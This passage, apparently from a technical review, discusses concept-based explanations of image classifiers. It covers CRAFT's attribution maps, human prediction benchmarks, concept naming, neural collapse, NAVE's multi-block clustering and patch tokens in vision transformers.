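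CRAFT should avoid part of this problem because it draws each concept's random mask independently, even if the concepts always occur together in photographs. If jeans appear with chain saws but don't affect the logit, their index is zero. This works only if NMF has given jeans a separate vector. If nearly every crop with a saw blade also shows jeans, NMF may combine the two in one vector, and masking that vector can't show which of them affects the logit.

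## How a concept is shown to people, and whether it helps them

CRAFT presents each concept as a set of image crops, a synthetic image and a heatmap, because nobody can tell from the 2,048 numbers in a concept vector that it stands for, say, saw blades. Several research groups have tested whether displays like these help people understand a network.

### Crops, synthetic images and maps

The crops are those with the highest coefficients for the concept. They are easy to look at but can mislead, just as a channel's strongest activations can, which Fong and Vedaldi found to be a poor guide to its usual behaviour. If a concept covers both snow and white sand, but the ten highest-scoring crops all show snow, a viewer will call it "snow". A crop also usually contains several things, so if every top crop shows a blade against bark, a viewer can't tell from the crops alone whether the vector represents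 the blade or the bark.

To make a synthetic image, Fel and colleagues adjust its pixels step by step until its activations match the concept vector as closely as possible. The score they maximise combines how far the activations extend along the vector with how closely they point in its direction. Without the second part, an image that strongly excited every channel would score well for every concept. A penalty keeps the image from becoming noise. They use no photograph of a chain saw to make the image, so bark should appear in it only if the vector responds to bark. The image is therefore a partial check on the crops. Fel and colleagues judge by eye that the synthetic images agree with the crops.

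A concept attribution map is a heatmap showing which parts of one picture raised one concept's coefficient. Such maps located the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants" in the photograph of the astronaut labelled "shovel".

### How a concept attribution map is computed

Many heatmap methods calculate how a number, here a concept coefficient, changes when the pixels change slightly. Standard software can calculate how the activations depend on the pixels, but the next step, from activations to coefficients, is harder. No simple formula gives the coefficients, because they are the solution to an optimisation problem, non-negative least squares (NNLS). A solver approaches that solution in many small steps, and differentiating through all of them would take a lot of computation.

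Fel and colleagues avoid this by using conditions that any solution must satisfy. Write $a$ for the pooled activations of the picture. The coefficients $u$ minimise the error $\frac{1}{2}\|a - uW^{\top}\|^2$, and at the minimum the following holds for every concept $j$:

$$(uW^{\top} - a)\,W_j = \bar u_j, \qquad u_j \ge 0, \qquad \bar u_j \ge 0, \qquad u_j\,\bar u_j = 0$$

The quantity $\bar u_j$ is the rate at which the error would rise if the coefficient $u_j$ increased. If $u_j$ is positive, this rate must be zero, since otherwise a small change in $u_j$ would reduce the error. If $u_j$ is zero, the rate can be positive, which means that adding some of the concept would increase the error.

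The equations can be collected into one function $F$ that equals zero at the solution. When $a$ changes a little, $u$ and $\bar u$ must change so that $F$ stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a formula for the derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial (u, \bar u)}{\partial a} = -(\partial_1 F)^{-1}\,\partial_2 F$$

Here $\partial_1 F$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the solution and $\partial_2 F$ is its derivative with respect to the activations. The formula depends on the final solution but not on the steps the solver took to reach it. It requires the values $\bar u$, which scikit-learn's solver does not return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver.

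With a single concept vector $w$ and a positive coefficient, the condition is just $u\|w\|^2 - a\cdot w = 0$, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The invented vector for "blade" from before, (4, 0, 2), has a squared length of 20. The derivative of the "blade" coefficient is (0.2, 0, 0.1), so raising the average activation of channel 1 by one unit raises the coefficient by 0.2. In the photograph with average activations (8, 0, 1), the coefficient was 1.7 for "blade" and 0 for "jeans".

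Each average is taken over 49 positions, so each position has a weight of 1/49. Fel and colleagues make their maps with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that multiplies the derivatives by the activations at each position and adds the results. For example, a position on the blade with activations (40, 0, 6) would get a value of (0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 6)/49, or about 0.18, while a position that shows only sky, with activations (0, 0, 1), would get about 0.002. The 49 values add up to the coefficient of 1.7 (before Grad-CAM sets any negative values to zero), so in the final block the map breaks the coefficient down by position. But the grid is coarse, and CRAFT's maps have done poorly in a localisation test.

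Fel and colleagues reject the pseudo-inverse because it allows negative coefficients. The pseudo-inverse is a matrix that gives the best-fitting coefficients in one multiplication, so the derivatives can be read directly from it. For the photograph above, it gives "jeans" a coefficient of −0.24 and derivatives of (−0.04, 0.31, 0.08). The sky position would get a positive value on the map for "jeans", although the picture contains no jeans. With NNLS, the coefficient for "jeans" is zero and stays zero when the activations change slightly, so all its derivatives are zero and its map is blank.

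The shortcut is correct for the other invented photograph, (8, 3, 5), where both coefficients are positive and the two approaches give identical derivatives. They differ only when some coefficients are zero. This is the usual case in ResNet50, where nearly half of NMF's coefficients are zero.

Some heatmap methods hide parts of the picture and measure how much a score drops, so they need no derivatives. For CRAFT, this only requires solving the NNLS problem again for each altered picture. Heatmaps are even simpler to produce with ICE, because it gives every position its own coefficient from the start.

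Whichever method produces the map, it explains the coefficient and not the class score.

### Can people predict the network's answers?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) proposed a practical test of whether an explanation helps. If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its answers on new pictures, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, participants study five pictures with the network's answers and explanations, then predict its answers for seven new pictures. The new pictures come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. A heatmap that merely encoded the predicted class would let people score 100% without understanding the network. Participants can look back at the pictures they studied, so the test doesn't depend much on memory.

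The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of people who saw the same pictures and answers with no explanation. A score of 1 means the explanation made no difference. Another group saw heatmaps that did not depend on the network, to check whether any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the husky and wolf task, the network had learned from its training data to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The leaves task uses two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. In the third task, ResNet50 distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes, and it misclassifies half of the pictures. The network also misclassifies half of the husky and wolf pictures, so participants who name the correct animal will predict the network's answer about half the time.

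Fel and colleagues used this benchmark to compare CRAFT with ACE and with heatmaps:

| Explanation | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

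In the husky and wolf task, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answers 94% of the time, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM and 62% for no explanation. The maps seem to have helped, since the score was lower without them. But the task suits CRAFT unusually well, because a few crops of snow are enough to show what the network does.

On leaves, CRAFT's lead over SmoothGrad is too small to mean much. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for SmoothGrad, and each person answered only 21 questions. On foxes, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing and worse than the 60% accuracy of people who saw no explanation.

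The CRAFT and ACE groups had 22 to 32 people each. The baseline and heatmap scores come from the 2021 study, so Fel and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to CRAFT or a heatmap. Differences between the two sets of participants could explain a gap of a few points, but probably not the gap on huskies and wolves.

Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were least useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. They concluded that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for, and that this may be why they fail on foxes. CRAFT didn't help on foxes either, which weakens the popular argument that concepts show people what to look for. One possible reason is that a crop of an ear doesn't show whether the network responds to the ear's size, its outline or the colour of its fur.

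### A repeat of the benchmark with different displays

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark again with 465 participants to compare ACE and CRAFT with their own method, VisionLogic. They replaced the leaves task with one on otters and beavers because the leaves dataset was no longer available. CRAFT scored 0.89 on huskies and wolves, 0.92 on foxes, and 1.00 on otters and beavers, none significantly different from the baseline. VisionLogic scored 1.25, 0.98 and 1.10 on the same tasks, and only the 1.25 was significantly above the baseline.

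On huskies and wolves, people were right 61% of the time with CRAFT's explanations, compared with 94% in the original experiment. The drop is most likely due to how the concepts were displayed. For a fair comparison, Geng and colleagues showed every method's concepts as boxes on the picture. A box marks where a concept is but omits the gallery of crops that shows people what it is, so this experiment didn't test CRAFT as its developers intended people to use it. The result suggests that the original score of 1.53 depended heavily on the presentation.

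The tasks also differed slightly. People without explanations predicted the fox network correctly 86% of the time, up from 60% in the original, which suggests that the new pictures included fewer of the network's mistakes. A high baseline also limits the score. On otters and beavers the baseline was 89%, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

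Tests with people are slow, so researchers would like to replace them with automatic measures such as the deletion test. Colin and colleagues found that this test did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and the heatmaps that did best on it were, if anything, slightly less useful. They compared only six heatmap methods, and the relationship could be different for concepts. Still, the steep deletion curves for CRAFT's Sobol ranking are not evidence that the ranking helps people.

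Language models can also stand in for human participants. In *ConSim* (2025), they try to predict a classifier's answers from concept explanations. Fel and colleagues' experiment had already applied this kind of test to concept-based explanations, although the paper claims that nobody had. Language models may be able to use explanations that people find unclear, so their results need checking against human ones.

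Concept explanations have also helped people predict the output of text classifiers. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants who saw the new method's concepts correctly predicted a beer-review classifier's output 98% of the time, compared with 83% for an older concept method. But participants could apparently see the explanations while predicting, so some of this accuracy may come from explanations that revealed the answer.

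### Do sub-concepts look more coherent?

When a concept is unclear, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues recruited 37 laypeople and, through their own laboratory and company, 36 machine-learning experts.

In one task, participants saw five image crops from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts (p = 0.18). Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). The improvements are similar in size, so there is little reason to think that splitting concepts into sub-concepts helps laypeople but not experts. The evidence is weak for both groups, and the laypeople's result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two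 groups.

In the other task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fitted better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This result is statistically much stronger but less surprising, because the test crop came from the sub-concept's narrower selection of crops and was likely to resemble the others in it. Showing that going back a layer is what helps would require comparing these sub-concepts with groups of the same size made by splitting the concept at the original layer.

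People can find the odd one out without knowing what the other crops have in common. In one question from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the odd picture was the only one of a bird and also the only one of an animal with a black coat, so two people could both answer correctly but disagree about the concept.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured a similar problem in a related test. Participants see pictures that activate a channel strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the channel. Participants should have been right 50% of the time, but for ResNet-50 they were right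 60%. Apparently they could work out from the weakly activating pictures what the channel did not respond to and choose by elimination.

### How many concepts people can handle

CRAFT's bank has 25 concepts per class. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how well people handle this many concepts in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using named concepts rather than discovered ones. They showed 125 participants a picture with either 10 example pictures for each class or a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants with a list ticked the concepts they could see, and a formula turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes.

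| Concepts listed | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| None (example pictures) | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time over longer lists and missed more of the concepts on them. Perfect recognition would have produced 100% accuracy in the last column, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the formula gives the network's answer when every tick is correct. The missing third comes entirely from people failing to recognise concepts, and it removes nearly all of the advantage over example pictures.

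When asked to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. CRAFT's 25 concepts for a single class meet this limit, but explaining why a network chose one class over three others could involve four banks with 100 concepts in total. Fel and colleagues show two to six concepts at a time in their figures. This is probably closer to what people can use, but it leaves open how much of the prediction those few concepts account for.

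### Giving a concept a name

Since CRAFT returns no names, people have to supply them by looking at the crops. Fel and colleagues suggest image-captioning software as an aid.

The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues is the best evidence on how well people do this. They used sparse autoencoders, instead of NMF, to extract features from six vision transformers. They showed participants each feature through a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it and a heatmap for each photograph, much like CRAFT's three displays. Some participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond, and others described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, 377 people's answers remained.

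People could usually tell roughly where a feature would respond. Their median clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their descriptions agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network, yet they were more confident in them, with an average rating of 3.7 out of 5. Confidence in a name is therefore poor evidence that it is right, and someone who names concepts alone, as researchers often do, cannot notice the disagreement.

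People can even disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters looked at images for each NMF dimension and decided whether they shared a meaning (such as "all dogs"), a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither. When most raters considered a dimension visual, those who disagreed most often chose "neither". The network may respond to a subtle texture that a person doesn't recognise as anything in particular.

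In the user study for *CFM* (2026), 152 people rated how consistent the images for each concept looked. They gave lower ratings to concepts that respond to many different images, as one would expect if those concepts are more general. A low rating can therefore mean that a concept is broad, and discarding low-rated concepts would bias the explanation towards narrow concepts that are easy to name.

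Researchers can reduce some of the bias by asking people to name a concept before showing them the picture it came from. In *Concept Retrieval* (2025), participants first judged whether a set of images shared a concept and described it in one to four words. They then saw the picture that the concept was supposed to come from and decided whether it contained what they had described. In the astronaut example, people would name the crops "ski pants" before seeing the spacesuit, so the photograph couldn't influence the name.

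Software can also propose names. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, group a network's activations at several layers and prompt a language model to name what distinguishes groups of images that the network processes in almost the same way. This saves labour, but the names are still guesses based on examples. Names can instead be taken from a labelled dataset, but they then depend on which dataset is used. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 channels of a scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, and got very different names for 60 of them. One channel was labelled a "pool table" detector using one part and a "horse" detector using the other.

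A stricter way to check a concept's name is to change the named attribute in an image and see whether the concept's activation changes. Klotz and Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match features to labelled attributes and then test each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature represents that attribute, its activation should change in the expected direction, and unrelated features should stay the same. This test can prove a name wrong, which looking at more crops rarely does. But it needs image pairs for each attribute, so someone must think of "ski pants" before anyone can check that name.

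## What the final encoder block keeps and loses

Most CRAFT users start at the final encoder block. Fel and colleagues warn that the choice of layer critically affects which concepts a method finds, because a network can merge several patterns as it processes a picture. The final block has clear advantages for explaining a prediction, but by then the network has lost or blurred some information about the picture.

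### Why researchers choose the final block

Late layers contain more abstract features. Boubekki and colleagues grouped activations from different depths and found that groups from shallow layers follow the edges in a picture, while groups from deep layers reflect the information the classifier receives. Late layers are therefore a better place to look for concepts like "saw blade" rather than "diagonal edge".

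In a ResNet, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the final block, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a class score. A concept from an earlier block still has to pass through more layers, and its effect depends on which other concepts are present.

A ResNet's blocks form a chain, so everything that affects the prediction has to pass through every block. The fact that it passes through the final block is therefore a weaker argument for analyzing that block than it seems.

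### The coarse grid

Each position in the final block of a standard ResNet50 corresponds to a cell of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a square object is 40 pixels wide and its centre lies where four of these cells meet. Marking all four cells covers 64 by 64 pixels, which gives an IoU of 1,600/4,096, or 0.39. Marking fewer cells gives a lower IoU. The previous block has a 14 by 14 grid, where marking the four smaller cells in the middle of the object gives an IoU of 1,024/1,600, or 0.64.

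The response at a position can in principle depend on the whole picture, although nearby pixels have the most influence. A strong response at one position is therefore only rough evidence of where the pattern is.

### Neural collapse

Fel and colleagues blame some of CRAFT's unclear concepts on neural collapse. In their account, a classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so it gradually merges the activations of images from the same class, which also blends different concepts.

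Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped misclassifying the training images. During this phase, the pooled activations for each class moved towards their mean until little variation within the class remained.

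The class means also moved into a symmetric arrangement. Papyan and colleagues subtracted the average of all the means from each one and found that the resulting vectors approached equal lengths and spread as far from each other as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of these vectors approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is about −0.001, so the vectors are almost at right angles. Each class's weights in the linear layer came to point in the same direction as its centered mean, and the network in effect predicted the class with the nearest mean.

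The loss of variation within classes is what could prevent concept discovery. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure it with a ratio that Papyan and colleagues also used:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2}$$

$h(x)$ is the vector of pooled activations for image $x$, $\mu_y$ is the mean of its class and $\mu$ is the average of all class means. The numerator is the spread within classes and the denominator is the spread between them. If the ratio fell to zero, every training photograph of a chain saw would have the same 2,048 pooled values. A single concept vector would then reproduce all of them exactly, and NMF could not separate the blade and the jeans into different concepts.

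### How far neural collapse holds

An ordinary ResNet50 is probably far from complete collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, so the pictures were identical in every pass, and on ImageNet they counted the last phase of training as starting at 99.6% training accuracy. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) and *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) also place collapse in the phase when training error or loss is practically zero. A network trained on different random crops in each pass is less likely to reach that phase.

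Exact collapse is also mainly a theoretical result. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the mathematical models that predict it usually treat the final features as free variables that don't depend on the input images. In real networks, the final features vary less within a class than those of intermediate layers, but they still vary.

Hui and colleagues found that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, collapsed only on its training images, and some VGG networks did not fully collapse even on those. Larger training sets weakened collapse on training images and strengthened it on test images.

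Collapse matters for CRAFT because Fel and colleagues build the concept bank from training photographs, where collapse is strongest. A user who suspects collapse could build the bank from validation photographs instead and see whether the concepts become clearer. Hui and colleagues point out that two networks can separate the classes equally well when only one has collapsed, so collapse is a common result of training but isn't necessary for classification.

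The variation that remains after neural collapse can still contain a lot of information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet18 on the merged labels. The activations formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues found these smaller clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier to tell all ten apart. It classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on the ten original labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

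However, airplanes and dogs look very different and never appear in the same photograph, unlike a saw and its user's jeans. Yang and colleagues also used t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions by which ones are close together, so it can reveal small differences that NMF would miss. For example, if a class mean has a length of 10 and its two subgroups lie 0.5 to either side of it, at right angles to the mean, one concept vector reproduces all but 0.25 of a total squared length of 100.25, so NMF gains almost nothing by separating the subgroups.

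Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.57 for NMF on ResNet50's last layer, which is more direct evidence against full neural collapse. If the activations had collapsed to one point, a single concept would have brought the error close to zero. The final block may well blend some concepts, but full collapse can't be the cause.

CRAFT tries to separate a blended concept by factorising again at an earlier layer. This should often help, although Hui and colleagues report preliminary signs of collapse in earlier layers too.

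### NAVE: clustering several blocks at once

Boubekki and colleagues combine encoder blocks instead of choosing one. Their method, NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations), divides an image into regions that the encoder processes similarly. It uses neither labels nor the classifier head, so retraining only the head would leave its maps unchanged.

NAVE takes the output of each selected block and enlarges it to the grid of the shallowest one. At each position, it scales each block's activations to length 1, multiplies them by a factor that depends on the number of channels, and joins the blocks' activations into one vector. It groups these vectors into $K$ clusters with k-means, producing a map that assigns each position to one cluster. A person interprets each cluster by looking at the training patches closest to its centre.

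A cluster can cover regions that don't touch. In one chest X-ray, for example, NAVE put both lungs in the same cluster. Boubekki and colleagues recommend fitting the clusters on many pictures of a class, so that each cluster keeps the same meaning across pictures.

The factor for each block is the number of channels in the shallowest selected block divided by one more than the number of channels in that block. ResNet50's last three blocks have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so their factors are about 1, 0.5 and 0.25. K-means uses squared distances, so the factors become about 1, 1/4 and 1/16. When NAVE combines these blocks, the final one therefore has much less influence on the clusters than the first.

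Boubekki and colleagues also used NAVE to show how a small cue can spread in the late layers. They trained a ResNet50 to detect pneumonia in X-rays after adding a small black box to every healthy X-ray, which let the network learn the box instead of the disease. When a test X-ray contained the box, a single cluster from the last two blocks covered an area far larger than the box, while the clusters for the lungs changed little. They show only two X-rays, but the spread is what one would expect from features that depend on a wide area of the image.

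### Can one classify pictures from the concepts alone?

To test how much information the concepts retain, Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict a picture's class from its concepts. They used a ResNet50 fine-tuned on each dataset, and every method had 20 concepts per class. STL10 has ten everyday classes, and CUB200 has 200 bird species.

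| Input to the random forest | STL10 accuracy | CUB200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the network's own head) | 87.6% | 56.8% |
| "Net2Vec" | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| CRAFT | 88.6% | 57.2% |
| NAVE, last block | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| NAVE, last two blocks | 89.5% | 66.0% |
| NAVE, last three blocks | 86.2% | 54.6% |

The "Net2Vec" row probably uses the strongest raw channel at each position, not learned concept vectors.

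Every method in the table that uses only the last block matches or beats the network's own head. CONE-SHAP, which like ACE finds concepts by running cut-out patches through the network, also used the last block but reached only 10.4% on STL10 and 1.1% on CUB200, close to guessing. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that such patches are too unlike the pictures the network was trained on. The other methods' results show that concepts from the final block can keep enough information to tell even bird species apart about as well as the network does. It's less clear that the concepts improve on the network, because a random forest can use combinations of concepts that a linear head can't, and the head may have been poorly trained. In a separate study, a smaller ResNet34 reached 79.1% on CUB200, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet50 and 66.0% for NAVE's best result.

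Accuracy may fall with three blocks because NAVE gives the shallowest one too much weight. When Boubekki and colleagues left out the factors but still scaled each block's activations to length 1, the last three blocks reached 90.2% on STL10, the best result. They did not report this comparison for CUB200. Their own explanation for the drop is different. They suggest that the shallowest block adds less compressed information, which makes classification harder for the random forest.

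They also say that the scaling matters less for the last two blocks because both have the same number of channels. This is probably a slip, since ResNet50's last two blocks have 1,024 and 2,048 channels.

### Can the concepts locate objects?

The other main test was whether one of a method's regions matches an object in the picture. For each picture, Boubekki and colleagues drew a box around every region and chose the one that best overlapped the true box around the object. A picture counted as correct if the IoU of these two boxes was above 0.5. The encoder was a ResNet50 trained without labels using DINO, and the pictures came from two standard datasets.

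| Method | Regions per picture | VOC07 | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, last block | 10 | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| SLIC | not stated | 43.1% | 46.0% |
| CONE-SHAP | 10 | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| NAVE, last block | 5 | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| NAVE, last two blocks | 5 | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| NAVE, last three blocks | 5 | 60.5% | 61.7% |

SLIC cuts a picture into patches without using the network at all, and CONE-SHAP finds its concepts from such patches.

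On VOC07, clustering the final block scores nearly twice as high as applying CRAFT to it. The block evidently contains enough spatial information to locate many objects, so most of CRAFT's shortfall comes from the method or from how Boubekki and colleagues ran it. Adding the preceding block raises the score by only about four more points.

The experiment probably understates the drawbacks of a coarse grid, though, because Boubekki and colleagues used a ResNet50 with a dilated last block. Dilation spreads out the weights of each feature detector so that it covers a wider area without shrinking the grid. For a 224-pixel picture, the final grid would normally be 14 by 14, the same as in the block before, compared with 7 by 7 in an ordinary ResNet50.

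A different test shows the loss of detail more clearly. With a ResNet18, Boubekki and colleagues gave each region its most common true label and compared the result with the true outlines of everything in the picture. The average IoU was 43% for the last block, 52% for the last two and 83% for the last three. Smaller regions score higher in this test because each is less likely to contain several kinds of objects, so better features don't explain the whole gain. But the results do show that a coarse map can't follow most outlines closely.

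### Was the comparison fair to CRAFT?

CRAFT used ten concepts per picture and NAVE used five clusters, a difference that could greatly affect the comparison. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, NAVE's score on VOC07 with the last two blocks rose from 53.2% with three clusters to 61.2% with five, then fell to 44.1% with seven. More clusters tend to break an object into pieces, none of which fills the box. Boubekki and colleagues chose five because it worked best overall for NAVE, and they report no such search for CRAFT. CONE-SHAP did much better than CRAFT with the same ten concepts, so the number of concepts can't fully explain CRAFT's result.

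Boubekki and colleagues also fitted CRAFT to one picture at a time. CRAFT is designed to find patterns that recur across many pictures of a class, which it can't do with a single picture. An encoder trained with DINO doesn't predict classes, so they had no predicted class to use for selecting more pictures. Nothing in CRAFT favors concepts that cover a whole object, either.

The scores are also higher than one could achieve in practice, because choosing the best region requires the true box. Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates NAVE's performance. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 45.2% on VOC07 with five clusters and 52.6% with three, so much of the score comes from neighbouring areas having similar colours and textures, and from choosing the best region afterwards. They did not report a score for an untrained ResNet50, but if it also scored about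 45%, the final block's 59.7% would be about 15 points above the untrained baseline.

CRAFT's score of 30.5% is below that of the untrained transformer. Its concepts are poorly suited to drawing boxes around objects, but they allowed accurate classification in the previous test, so the low score doesn't mean they contain less information than random features.

### Prototypes from one block or three

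Boubekki and Clemmensen tested a stricter way of classifying from clusters, using a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet. Each position in a new picture votes for the class of its nearest cluster centre, which they call a prototype, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. The method learns no further weights, so the votes themselves explain the prediction.

With ten prototypes per class from the last block, accuracy on CUB200 was 75.2%, compared with 79.1% for the original network. With five per class on STL10, it was 85.5%, compared with 86.1%. These losses are small considering that each position contributes only one vote, regardless of how strong its activations are. The prototype method also did better on CUB200 than ProtoPNet, a network designed to learn prototypes during training, which reached 66.4%.

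Using the last three blocks lowered accuracy to 52.8% on CUB200 and 77.9% on STL10. Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that shallower features make the classification signal less distinct. Here too, the weighting may explain part of the drop, because they divide each block's activations by its number of channels. The last of the three blocks therefore again has only a sixteenth of the first one's weight in squared distances. A fairer test would give the blocks equal weight or tune the weights.

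Boubekki and Clemmensen also considered using the linear layer's weights as prototypes, which would need no clustering. On CUB200, the average cosine between a class's weights and its images' activations was only 0.51, compared with 0.93 for a single k-means centre. This need not conflict with neural collapse, in which weights and class means align, because the alignment applies only after subtracting the overall mean, which they apparently did not do. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so all the classes share a large common part, and even perfect neural collapse would give a cosine below 1.

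The best layer thus depends on the question. The final block is the sensible place to start for explaining why a class got its score, because the effect of each concept can be calculated exactly and the block keeps nearly all the accuracy. Adding the preceding block helps to show where things are, and Boubekki and colleagues recommend the last two blocks for ResNet50. Going further back gives sharper maps, but the regions increasingly follow edges and colours.

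### The class token in transformers

Much of this reasoning does not carry over to vision transformers (ViTs). *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022) describes how a ViT divides an image into square patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of numbers comparable to the activations at one position. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, and the grid stays this size in every block. The network also adds a class token, which gathers information from all the patches.

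In many ViTs, the head takes only the class token as input. After the final block, no information passes from the patch tokens to the class token, so removing a concept from the patch tokens there can't change the prediction. Removing it at an earlier block can, but the class token still holds the information it has already received. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports this problem for ViT-B/16, a common medium-sized ViT. Concepts in the patch tokens reconstructed the features well, but removing them had little effect on the class scores, and the concept maps were diffuse. The paper concludes that deletion tests for ViTs need to account for the class token.

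It also claims that no existing method was designed to find concepts in both convolutional networks and ViTs, but it overlooks NAVE and *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. The latter factorises the class token of ViTs and the pooled activations of ResNets.

The class token fits CRAFT quite well. CRAFT already describes each crop with a single vector, so the class token can replace the pooled activations. If the head is linear, one can still calculate each concept's contribution exactly. But the class token has no spatial positions, so making a concept attribution map requires tracing the concept's coefficient back to an earlier layer or to the pixels.

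Some transformers, such as Swin and PVT, have no class token. These two reduce their grid in stages and average their patch tokens before the linear layer, as a ResNet does with the positions in its feature map. DINOv2 usually gives its classifier both the class token and the average of the patch tokens.

### What patch tokens contain

Self-attention links the tokens and lets each one take in information from the whole picture. Boubekki and colleagues say that a token's receptive field stays constant because the token corresponds to a specific patch, but that patch is only where the token started.

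In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict a picture's class from one ordinary patch token, chosen at random from that picture. With tokens from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier was right 50% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A token from a patch of grass can therefore contain information about the dog standing on it, so a concept that responds there need not be "grass".

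Some tokens are especially misleading. Many ViTs produce a few high-norm patch tokens, whose values have a much larger sum of squares than those of other patch tokens. Earlier researchers had found that these tokens tend to appear where a patch resembles its neighbours, as in a plain background, and proposed that the network reuses them to store information about the whole picture. Baxevanakis and colleagues largely confirmed this. In the largest DINOv2 model, a single high-norm token predicted the class correctly 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the class token. It predicted its own position only 8% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary token.

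High-norm tokens also appear in some small models, but the evidence that they lose local information is weaker there. In a small OpenCLIP model, they were worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing the pixels of their patch but slightly better for identifying their exact position. The pattern differs again in Swin and PVT. In PVT, for example, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for predicting the class.

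The length of a token's vector matters in a factorisation because the error is squared. If one token is ten times as long as the others, leaving it unexplained adds 100 times as much to the error. The method may therefore use up a concept on a few background patches, and the concept map would label part of the sky as "dog".

Adding empty tokens called registers to the input gives the network somewhere else to store this information. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers removed the stray bright spots from the class token's attention maps in the largest DINOv2 model, and accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%.

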